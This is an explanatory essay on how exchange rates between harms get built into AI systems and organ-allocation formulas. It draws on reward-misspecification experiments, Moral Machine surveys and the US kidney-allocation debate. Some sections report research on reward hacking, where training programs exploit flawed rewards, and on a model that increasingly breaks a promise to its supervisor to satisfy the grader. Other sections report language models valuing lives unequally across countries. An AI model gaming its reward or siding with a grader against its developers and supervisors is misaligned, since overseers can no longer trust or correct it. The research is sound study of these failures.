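Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of wrong rewards. They trained small programs on nine of them in four simulators (traffic, Covid policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then scored the results by the reward they had intended. Five of the nine made that score drop.

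Four of the rewards included the right things with the wrong weights, and the summary of results lists only one of them as causing harm. The other five measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area, and four of them caused harm. This suggests that a wrong weight is usually less dangerous than a wrong or missing quantity. The evidence is thin, though, and one of the three weightings not listed as harmful, in the Atari game, lowered the true score when training ran longer.

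In the traffic simulator, the program was meant to keep journeys short but was rewarded for high average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it also raised average journey time because the waiting car never arrived. The behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew, so tests on the smaller ones would have given little warning.

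The insulin case shows that calling a weight wrong can itself be a value judgment. The program minimised a medical measure of the risk from blood sugar, and larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. A well-insured patient would call that a success, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because they judged it from the position of a patient with little money, for whom the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

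Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also used traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, and added the training of a language model. In each case the proxy correlated with the true goal during ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy broke that correlation and produced worse results than ordinary behaviour did. Penalising the program for departing too far from ordinary behaviour prevented the drop and still allowed some improvement. If ordinary behaviour for a car meant careful human driving, the penalty would also preserve whatever weights human drivers give to cyclists.

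Newer experiments with language models make wrong weights look more dangerous than Pan's table does. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems and added a second reward for short answers. When only correctness was rewarded, a small model solved 48% of test problems within four attempts and a larger one solved 63%. When both rewards counted equally, the figures fell to 14% and 22%, and the models mostly gave a bare guess.

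Cutting the weight on brevity to 0.1, against 0.9 for correctness, barely helped, with scores of 20% and 21%. When the second reward was instead for negative answers, a deliberate flaw in the marking, the same weights were safe for the larger model but not for the smaller one. The larger model stayed at 62%, while the smaller one scored 4%.

The training method was part of the cause. It compares several attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the spread then makes training reinforce a short wrong answer equally strongly whether brevity is worth 0.1 or 0.5. A driving system trained this way might have a similar problem, because in most simulated trips nobody gets hurt and only speed and comfort differ. Maths problems are weak evidence for that, but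 a developer's report from November, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the same pattern in a search agent, whose scores for cost and use of sources improved while its answers got worse.

Li and colleagues largely solved the problem by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. The larger model then solved 58% of problems, with answers 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. This method works when one goal clearly comes first, but it doesn't help designers who have to trade deaths against lifelong impairments, because preventing each is a main goal.

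### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a capable model would understand what its developers meant and make up for a badly weighted reward. The paper studies versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces the high-scoring ones.

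The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
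|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed what it took to be the grader's preference, and the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second honesty test showed the same pattern. On average across 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, later versions also favoured the grader's preferences more over those of users and developers, although the evidence from some tests was mixed.

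If this carries over to harm measures, the weights in the grader will affect a model's behaviour more than the instructions do. A company could tell a model to protect people from lasting injury, grade it on MAIS3+ injuries and get a model that avoids those instead. The experiment involved language models writing code, so it is only a reason to check the grader's weights. The finding doesn't apply to a planner with a fixed formula, because such a planner doesn't predict what a grader will reward.

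### People have hidden weights too

People also trade one harm against another, usually without stating the rate. Before the national liver score, two transplant centres could rank the same pair of patients differently. This inconsistency has drawbacks, but it can also keep every centre from making the same mistake.

Suppose many committees each choose between A and B, using weights spread evenly from 0.04 to 0.10. About 44% of them choose A. If the right weight is 0.142, the committees gain an average of 16.3 healthy years per choice. That is more than the 10 gained by a program that always uses 0.06, but less than the 21.3 gained by one that always uses the right weight.

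The protection disappears if the committees all lean the same way, as most of the American doctors surveyed about disability did. A program's error is also easier to find and correct, because researchers could test the liver formula but can't rerun a surgeon's private judgment.

Many errors in a weight don't change the choice. Any weight above 0.067 favours B, so using 0.1 when 0.2 is right still leads to B. When a car compares hundreds of similar paths, a slightly wrong weight will usually shift it to a path a few centimetres away. But when the actions are quite different, such as swerving or braking, the best option can change abruptly, as the budget did. Designers can find these cases by working out the weight at which the choice changes and checking whether it falls within the range that reasonable people defend, as it does for the invented legs.

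*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a flawed objective becomes more dangerous as the system optimising it becomes more capable, because a weak optimiser can't find the extreme plans that the objective would score highly. The paper accepts that most known cases of systems exploiting their rewards were harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective. In the paper's model, limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. But even a simple program can do harm. The liver score only sorted a list, and its five-year cap still counted against young adults.

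## Can the weights be learned from the public or from language models?

If no medical fact determines the right weight, a designer can try to learn it from people's choices, as researchers did for the newer DALY weights. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a cheaper source. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can answer thousands of questions about such choices in an hour.

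### Forty million decisions

The largest attempt to collect the public's choices was a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

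The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since one group always dies, people spared the young about 75% of the time. Preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people were weaker.

The figure of 0.49 measures how consistently people choose to spare the young over the old, not how much more weight they give a young life. If everyone thought an old person's death was very slightly less bad than a young person's, everyone would spare the young and the figure would be 1. To set a weight, a planner needs to know how many old lives people would give up to save one young life.

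Preferences also differed between countries, and Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is mostly Latin American. People in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for high-status characters, so a carmaker that adopted local preferences would favour executives more in those countries.

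John Harris, who objected to QALYs in the 1980s, attacked the Moral Machine project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He denied that public agreement makes it morally permissible to program cars accordingly. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people generally preferred to treat both groups equally when given that option. The Moral Machine website didn't offer it, so its results couldn't distinguish people who thought age should matter from people who thought it shouldn't but had to choose.

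Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They also acknowledge that every dilemma had certain deaths and perfectly identified victims, which no real car will encounter. They say that policymakers shouldn't necessarily follow public opinion, but should expect a backlash if a car sacrifices children. That seems a reasonable use of the results, since Germany's ethics commission could keep its ban on age distinctions and still want to know how many people it has to persuade.

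### Fitting weights to driving choices

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (December 2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues turned people's choices into a formula that a car could use. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and kept the answers of 87. Each person judged 24 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

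The model adds up the weights of an action's attributes to give a score, U. The probability that someone chooses action A over action B is then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(U_B − U_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The table shows some of the weights from the first version of the model, for scenarios in which somebody is severely injured or killed.

| Change to an action | Change in its score |
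|---|---|
| The victim dies instead of being severely injured | −1.15 |
| The victim is a child instead of someone over 80 | −1.30 |
| The car commits a minor infraction, such as briefly entering a bus lane | −1.71 |
| The car commits a severe violation, such as running a red light | −1.87 |

Taken literally, these weights imply that a car should kill someone lawfully rather than disable them by illegally entering a bus lane. The formula predicts that 64% of people would agree. The participants almost certainly didn't believe this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count and only 13% said the same of legality. The weights are probably misleading because several attributes tended to change together in the scenarios, so the model couldn't separate their effects on people's responses.

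Gros and colleagues noticed the overlap and dropped or merged the worst-affected weights. The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices not used to fit it, compared with about 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the participants, because no single set of weights can match the choices of people who disagree. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

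The experiment also left out the most important comparison, because no scenario asked people to choose between an action with no injury or a minor one and an action with a severe injury or a death. The formula always ranks the first above the second, whatever the other attributes. The researchers expected physical harm to outweigh everything else, as it had in a pilot with ten people. The rule may well be popular, but they assumed it instead of learning it from the experiment. The scenarios also gave no probabilities, so the weights can't be used to judge whether a small chance of a death is worse than a large chance of a broken leg.

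A fit like this can show that certain attributes matter to a group of people, and it can predict the group's choices somewhat better than chance. But the sample was too narrow to show what the Dutch public thinks. Higher accuracy wouldn't make the weights right either, because a model that predicted every choice perfectly would also reproduce any prejudice behind those choices.

### Exchange rates between lives

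In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 23 language models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The larger models' answers were consistent enough to fit a single scale of value, or utility. Fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three states produced circular preferences, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

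To find exchange rates, the researchers varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope, a, then one life in one country equals e^((difference in b)/a) lives in the other. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. Its answers also ranked its own well-being, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

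The formula can turn small differences in b into large differences in the exchange rate. If b differs by 0.5, a slope of 1 gives an exchange rate of 1.6, but a slope of 0.2 gives 12. Because the formula uses a logarithm, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds as much utility as saving two people instead of one. In a count of deaths or DALYs, the first increase is worth 1,000 times as much as the second. The curve fitted the answers well, which suggests that the answers also give less value to each additional life, and this is a reason not to use them to allocate a safety budget.

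*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged the result from Mazeika and colleagues by adding a neutral option, after which GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across countries. However, Mazeika and colleagues had swapped the order of the options, so an indifferent model that always answered "A" would have come out as indifferent. Their method therefore seems to have detected a lean, though it may be only a tie-breaker that disappears when the model can call a tie. How much the lean matters depends on what the software is for. A chatbot can decline to rank two nationalities, but a program that must choose where to send one ambulance has to break the tie, which it could do by drawing lots.

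A larger re-test suggests there is no single exchange rate to find. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the same questions both on their own and within a request to write a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would raise the US government's figure of 9.5 serious injuries per death to about 23 or lower it to about four.

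Language models also value time inconsistently. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that the compensation models suggest for an hour's delay varies by country, and that some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. Differences in wages and living costs justify some of the variation between countries. But if a car's planner used these figures to trade delay against injury, it would take more risk to save an hour in some countries than in others.

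### Kidneys and coin tosses

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared nine models with people who had taken part in earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. In one set of 14 questions, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People went against the majority 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

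Another test used eight imaginary patients who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants usually put age first, but would choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Two others, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, always chose the lighter drinker. Such a rule gives no exchange rate between attributes, because nothing else can outweigh the favoured one.

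When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the questions and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. A coin toss is a serious answer to some of these questions because it gives two people equal chances when nobody can justify preferring one of them.

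Dickerson and colleagues gave four smaller models further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. But a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, scored 78% after learning from the same data. The trained models also began to flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had chosen to flip.

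### Reading values from medical decisions

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, May 2026) tested 12 models on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Twenty-five American physicians answered the same questions, and in 24 of the cases no more than 70% of them chose the same answer. Each model answered every question ten times. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent where physicians were divided.

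The researchers had labelled each option according to whether it promoted or violated four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They worked out which weights on those values best explained each set of choices. Most models fell within the range of the physicians, but GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro did not. These four gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

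The percentages depend partly on how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled them, the ranking of models by their distance from the physicians held up fairly well, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The choices hadn't changed, so a statement such as "this model puts autonomy first" can depend on who did the labelling.

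Rewording the cases, however, had little effect. It reversed fewer than 9% of the choices made by three models, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question. This is compatible with the instability that Trhlik and colleagues found, because they changed the task around the question as well as its wording, and an exchange rate can change a lot without reversing a particular choice.

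The models' consistency also removes a protection that patients can get from differences in human judgment. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, but asking the same model again will probably produce the same answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting several models with different priorities, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers.

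### Telling a model the weight

A designer could avoid learned weights by stating the right weight in the instructions. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such an instruction. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The prompt stated how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, as one of 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20.

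Decision theory gives the correct response. A patient should count as high-risk if her probability of diabetes is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold for answering "high" is 1/21, or about 5%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 95% if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss. There should therefore be more "high" answers when a miss is treated as worse, and fewer when a false alarm is.

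Liu and colleagues tried three wordings on each model, and only two of the 12 combinations passed this test. In eight of the others, a bigger number mostly shifted the answers in the same direction, whichever error it described. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed when the description of a miss changed from "20 times the cost" to "20 times as costly". Measurements of the models' internal activity showed that it encoded both the patient's risk and which error was worse, but the models didn't combine the two correctly.

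When the prompt gave no weights, the models still had to use some cutoff, and they labelled between 51% and 72% of the women who stayed free of diabetes as high-risk. These models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so current ones may do much better. But the test takes little effort, and anyone who puts a weight into a prompt should run it. A safer design would have a model estimate only the probability and use an ordinary formula to apply the weights.

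### Models as stand-ins for the public

Other results are more encouraging. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before the human results were public, so it couldn't have copied them. Its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that it picked the life that the majority preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs.

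The study also estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life. The value implied by GPT-5.4's answers was within 50% of the value from people's answers, and the difference could have been due to chance. That is impressive for a model that nobody had trained on the task, but it is too imprecise for some decisions. In the invented choice between saving an 80-year-old and preventing three leg impairments, the result changes at a weight of about 0.067. An error of up to 50% on a weight of 0.055 gives a range of 0.028 to 0.083, which is wide enough to change the result. The question also concerned people's own lives, and willingness to give up five years of one's own life for a higher income doesn't imply willingness to let a stranger die five years early.

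Language models can match people's judgments well on average but poorly where people disagree with each other. *UtilityBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between models' and 25 people's rankings of 1,500 errors by how bad their consequences would be. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between seven models and 137 physicians in which preventive services they chose to discuss with a patient. But agreement between models and physicians was 94% for services on which most physicians agreed and 21% for services that divided them. Where physicians were divided, 38% of them gave priority to advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with 9% of the physicians simulated by the models.

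Disagreement with people isn't always a fault. Several models in that study chose services that would gain more life-years per choice than the ones physicians chose. Whether the models' choices were better depends on whether life-years are the right measure, and neither the models' answers nor the physicians' can show that.

### Should learned weights decide?

The best argument for learning weights from the public is that the alternatives are often worse. A survey asks some of the people who will share the road with the car, while an engineer who sets a weight by squaring the factorial of an injury's rank consults nobody. Researchers can also repeat a survey when attitudes or vehicles change, and Gros and colleagues propose doing so continuously. Awad and colleagues expect that views may change once driverless cars have killed identifiable people, which would be a good reason to repeat the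 survey.

Averaging can give a minority's answers little influence, however. Suppose 90% of respondents think a year of a wheelchair user's life should count as 0.7, and the other 10%, who use wheelchairs themselves, think it should count as 1. The average is 0.73, barely higher than if the survey had left out wheelchair users, the people most affected. Researchers could give their answers more influence, but they would have to decide how much, because the survey results don't determine that.

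Mazeika and colleagues suggest adjusting a model's values to match those of a citizens' assembly, a representative group that discusses an issue before reaching a view. Discussion could help with this problem, since wheelchair users could tell the others what their lives are like. But they tested the idea with simulated citizens based on census profiles. If models tend to underplay minority views, as they did with the physicians, a simulated assembly may leave out the people the discussion is meant to include.

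Even a perfectly representative survey would measure only what people prefer, which can differ from what is right. Hardly anyone wants a car to adopt all the preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment. A designer who keeps the preference for saving more lives but rejects the one for saving executives over homeless people is applying a moral standard that didn't come from the data. The designer has to use that same standard to decide whether to keep the preference for saving the young.

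This objection is weaker for weights that compare harms, such as how many broken legs are as bad as one death, than for weights that compare people. Any of the people asked could suffer a broken leg or die, so their answers are probably the best evidence available. But when they say whose death matters less, they are often judging someone else's claim to protection, and that claim is no weaker because a large majority agrees.

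## How can the value judgments be made visible and open to challenge?

An objective that covers more than one outcome implies exchange rates between those outcomes, even if its designers never wrote the rates down. People need to know these rates before they can object to them.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, show how to work one out from a reward function, the formula that scores a driving program during training. They compare the scores for a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked tie when

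score for parking = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash

One of their cases is a 2018 program for crossing intersections. It loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A crossing takes about four seconds, so a success scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving and waiting score the same on average when the chance of crossing safely is 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores better than waiting as long as the car covers more than about 110 metres per crash. To raise that threshold to 100,000 km per crash, the designers would have to increase the collision penalty from 10 to about 9 million.

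Most of the other formulas were worse. Knox and colleagues could evaluate nine, and seven of them ranked the crash above staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The strictest of the nine allowed a crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These were research programs, so they are weak evidence about the cars that companies now run.

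The same arithmetic works for single terms. One formula gives a point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so a car that is wrecked loses the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress, plus whatever it would have gained on the rest of the trip. Another deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, 50 for hitting a tree, and 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so one second in the opposite lane carries the same direct penalty as hitting ten pedestrians.

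Nobody seems to have intended these rates. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. Small penalties have a practical purpose, because a program that still drives badly may respond to a large one by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) still lists the way designers combine safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules among the weaknesses of published formulas.

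### Working backwards from a ranking

Some rules have no formula to inspect, but their decisions still imply weights. Before 2023, the US system for donor lungs sorted patients into 36 classes by distance from the donor hospital, age and blood type, then ranked patients within each class mostly by medical priority. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) looked for the points formula that best reproduced 6,466 of these rankings for adult donors.

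In their formula, each point of medical priority, on a scale from 0 to 100, adds 0.040 to a patient's score, and each nautical mile from the donor subtracts 0.007. Being 143 nautical miles closer therefore counts as much as 25 points of medical priority. Having the same blood type as the donor, rather than a different but compatible one, counts as much as being 288 nautical miles closer, or about 50 points of priority.

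The formula's rankings had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the real ones, but its constant rates simplify the actual rule. Under that rule, distance made no difference within 250 miles of the donor, but being outside that radius outweighed everything else. A patient with a priority of 90 at 251 miles ranked below one with a priority of 50 at 200 miles. The fitted formula ranks them the other way round, scoring the first patient 2.85 and the second 1.61.

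Medical priority was also a weighted measure, combining predicted survival over one year with and without a transplant and counting survival without one twice as heavily. Anyone auditing a score therefore has to check how each component was calculated as well as how the components were added together.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules, has since replaced the lung classes with a points score, approved for use in March 2023 according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. Valapour and colleagues report that repeated analyses of implied preferences led the OPTN to give 15% of the score to patients' biology and 20% to their access to transplants. For livers, OPTN's *Continuous Distribution* lists a similar analysis alongside the results of a 2023 exercise in which members of the public compared pairs of priorities. Starting from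 the old weights makes a new system easier to accept, but it carries over old judgments that may never have been deliberate.

### Alternatives to a single sum

Designers can also avoid fixing one exchange rate in advance. Suppose a city must choose between four driving programs, with these invented forecasts for the next ten years:

| Program | Deaths | Lasting impairments |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 400 |
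| Q | 12 | 250 |
| R | 13 | 260 |
| S | 20 | 150 |

**Reporting both measures** rules out R, because Q does better on each. Choosing Q over P accepts two more deaths to avoid 150 impairments, which implies that a death counts for less than 75 impairments. Choosing Q over S implies that a death counts for more than 12.5 impairments. Knox and colleagues note that some training methods can prepare for many weightings, so that people can choose the weights afterwards. The drawback is that somebody has to study the table and decide, which is practical for a city council's yearly decision but not for a car that has half a second to act. Choosing which harms get a column is still a value judgment, since a table of deaths and MAIS3+ injuries, for example, would leave out most whiplash.

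**Testing a range of weights** shows that Q is best at any rate between 12.5 and 75 impairments per death. Someone who favours 20 and someone who favours 60 can therefore agree on Q without agreeing on the rate. The OPTN has tools that let people change a weight and see how the ranking of patients changes. Testing a range doesn't settle the choice when the rate at which the best option changes falls inside the range, as it did for the three leg impairments. Somebody also still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to set the range.

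**Fixed limits** protect one outcome while the program improves another. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* describes a search for weights that would reduce deaths without increasing the current travel burden, while keeping the existing priority for children, the most urgent patients and certain blood types. If the city allows at most 300 impairments and then minimises deaths, it gets Q. If it lowers the limit to 240, it gets S, with eight more deaths and 100 fewer impairments. The limit therefore also implies an exchange rate between deaths and impairments, which becomes visible only when someone tries to change the limit. Setting the limit is a value judgment, and using current travel as the limit assumes that current travel is about right.

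**A strict priority for preventing deaths** selects P, and would still select it if P caused 40,000 impairments. Under uncertainty, the lower priorities would hardly ever matter, because two paths almost never carry exactly the same risk of death. Designers can treat very small differences as ties, but then they have to decide how small a difference must be to count as one. They also have to justify the order of the priorities.

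**Methods for moral disagreement** try to respect several views at once. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend giving each moral view a probability and, when the views can be compared, choosing the option that does best on average across them, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a planner facing the earlier choice between preventing one death at 80 and preventing three leg impairments at 30 gives equal probability to counting deaths and to counting healthy years, and uses the patients' weight of 0.142 for the impairments.

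Averaging the two views' scores requires a common unit. If a death on the first view matters as much as 10 healthy years on the second, preventing the death scores (10 + 10)/2 = 10 and preventing the impairments scores slightly higher, at (0 + 21.3)/2 = 10.65. If a death matters as much as 30 healthy years, preventing the death scores higher, at 20 against 10.65. Averaging therefore replaces an exchange rate between harms with one between moral theories, which seems even harder to justify. Giving each view half the budget avoids the common unit, but somebody must still decide which views get a share and how large it is.

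### Life-years or a fair chance of a kidney

Americans spent about a decade arguing over what their kidney-allocation algorithm should maximise. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation) describes the process. The earlier rules sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient who would not live long enough to use it fully, while a young patient got an older donor's kidney and later needed another.

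The main idea in the early years was to maximise life-years from transplant, the extra years patients would live with a transplant rather than on dialysis. A separate group of analysts, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, forecast who would gain. According to Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023), a transcript of a panel discussion of the book, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7% to 23%, while the share for people in their fifties would have fallen by about half.

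Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, objected to the proposal at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and had put off kidney failure through years of good care. The proposal would give him a worse chance of a transplant than if he had become ill when he was young. His two daughters had inherited the disease and faced the same prospect.

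A supporter of counting life-years could answer that Grawe had already had the healthy years that a sick 25-year-old was about to lose. But Robinson points out an effect that is harder to defend: the objective would also have favoured patients who were healthier to begin with, and these tended to be richer and white.

Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) dates a formal version of the plan to 2008. The planners dropped it after continued opposition to its effect on older patients. Their next proposal, in 2011, offered the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of patients with the longest predicted survival, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. They meant it to keep each age group's chance of a transplant about the same. The government objected that matching by age would break the Age Discrimination Act.

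The rule that took effect on 4 December 2014 kept the first part. *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* describes how the rule matches the best fifth of kidneys with the adults who have the longest predicted survival. The rule also improves access for patients whose immune systems reject most kidneys, and counts waiting time from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list much later. It allocates most other kidneys largely by waiting time.

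Age still affects who gets the best kidneys, because the survival prediction uses it. In the OPTN's published formula, each year of age above 25 adds 0.047 to the score of a patient without diabetes, and a previous transplant adds 0.398. Lower scores are better, so a previous transplant counts against a patient as much as being about 8.5 years older. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* warns that selecting for longevity can exclude old people so systematically that European law might treat it as direct discrimination.

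The compromise also reduces the total years of life gained from transplants. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* reports that the kidney system extended recipients' lives by an average of 8.8 years, and that other rules could raise this substantially. A community that knows this can defensibly choose more equal chances, but some patients will die sooner as a result.

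### What the public debate changed

The kidney debate changed the objective, which few consultations do. Weimer and Wilk trace how concerns about equity led the planners to modify their proposal. Forecasts by age group probably mattered more than access to the formula, since most people can understand a fall by half but could not work it out from an equation.

A British patient group objected to the liver score's five-year cap three years before the scheme began, but the cap stayed. The American process gave patients, donors and their families at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approved the rules. Many had also spent years meeting the doctors and analysts who drafted them.

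It is harder to show that the debate improved results for patients. The gap in transplant rates between racial groups on the waiting list narrowed after 2014, and Robinson credits the new way of counting waiting time. But the planners might have made that change without a public debate, and there is no comparable case without one to test this against. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* raises the possibility that middle-aged recipients bore a disproportionate share of extra deaths under the new rule.

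In a talk for Data & Society, Robinson says that debate creates opinions as well as collecting them, because participants in the kidney debate changed their minds about what was fair. This is a reason to be careful with surveys like those in the previous section. According to *One and done?*, a review of 15 studies of how communities want to allocate organs found no broad agreement on how to balance benefit against other criteria. Deliberation can narrow such differences, though Robinson admits that some people in the kidney debate were simply worn down.

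The process was also slow, and the old rules stayed in force throughout. Taking part requires time and travel, which are hardest for the sickest and poorest patients. In a comment on the liver score, quoted in OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*, a transplant centre called the new approach "burdensome and complicated".

A long debate can still miss something important. Robinson found that ten years of debate about kidneys, filling thousands of pages, hardly mentioned geography, although median waiting times were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued over the boundaries that could send a nearby donor's lungs to a less urgent patient in New Jersey. Within days, the lawsuit led the OPTN to replace the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital.

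### Documentation and appeals

Outsiders can't calculate an exchange rate if the designers leave out part of the formula. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the reward, how it discounted later rewards, when a trip ended and how long each time step lasted. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details. They suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions tend to have worse reward functions, but nobody has tested this.

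Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to record what a system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters, which bears directly on weights. This duty applies once the Act's high-risk rules take effect for the product concerned. Regulators can ask for the record, but the maker doesn't have to publish it, so patients and road users may never see it. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle rules. In the United States, the Section 504 rule on disability bans tools that value extending a disabled person's life less than extending a non-disabled person's, but it doesn't require hospitals to publish the weights their tools use.

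A drawback of publishing a formula is that people can use it to gain an advantage. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) discusses US heart transplant rules that give doctors a reason to put patients on a mechanical pump, which can raise the patients' priority. Longer use of one such pump has been linked to bleeding. Secrecy would leave the incentive in place for doctors who already know the rule, and would make the problem harder for everyone else to notice.

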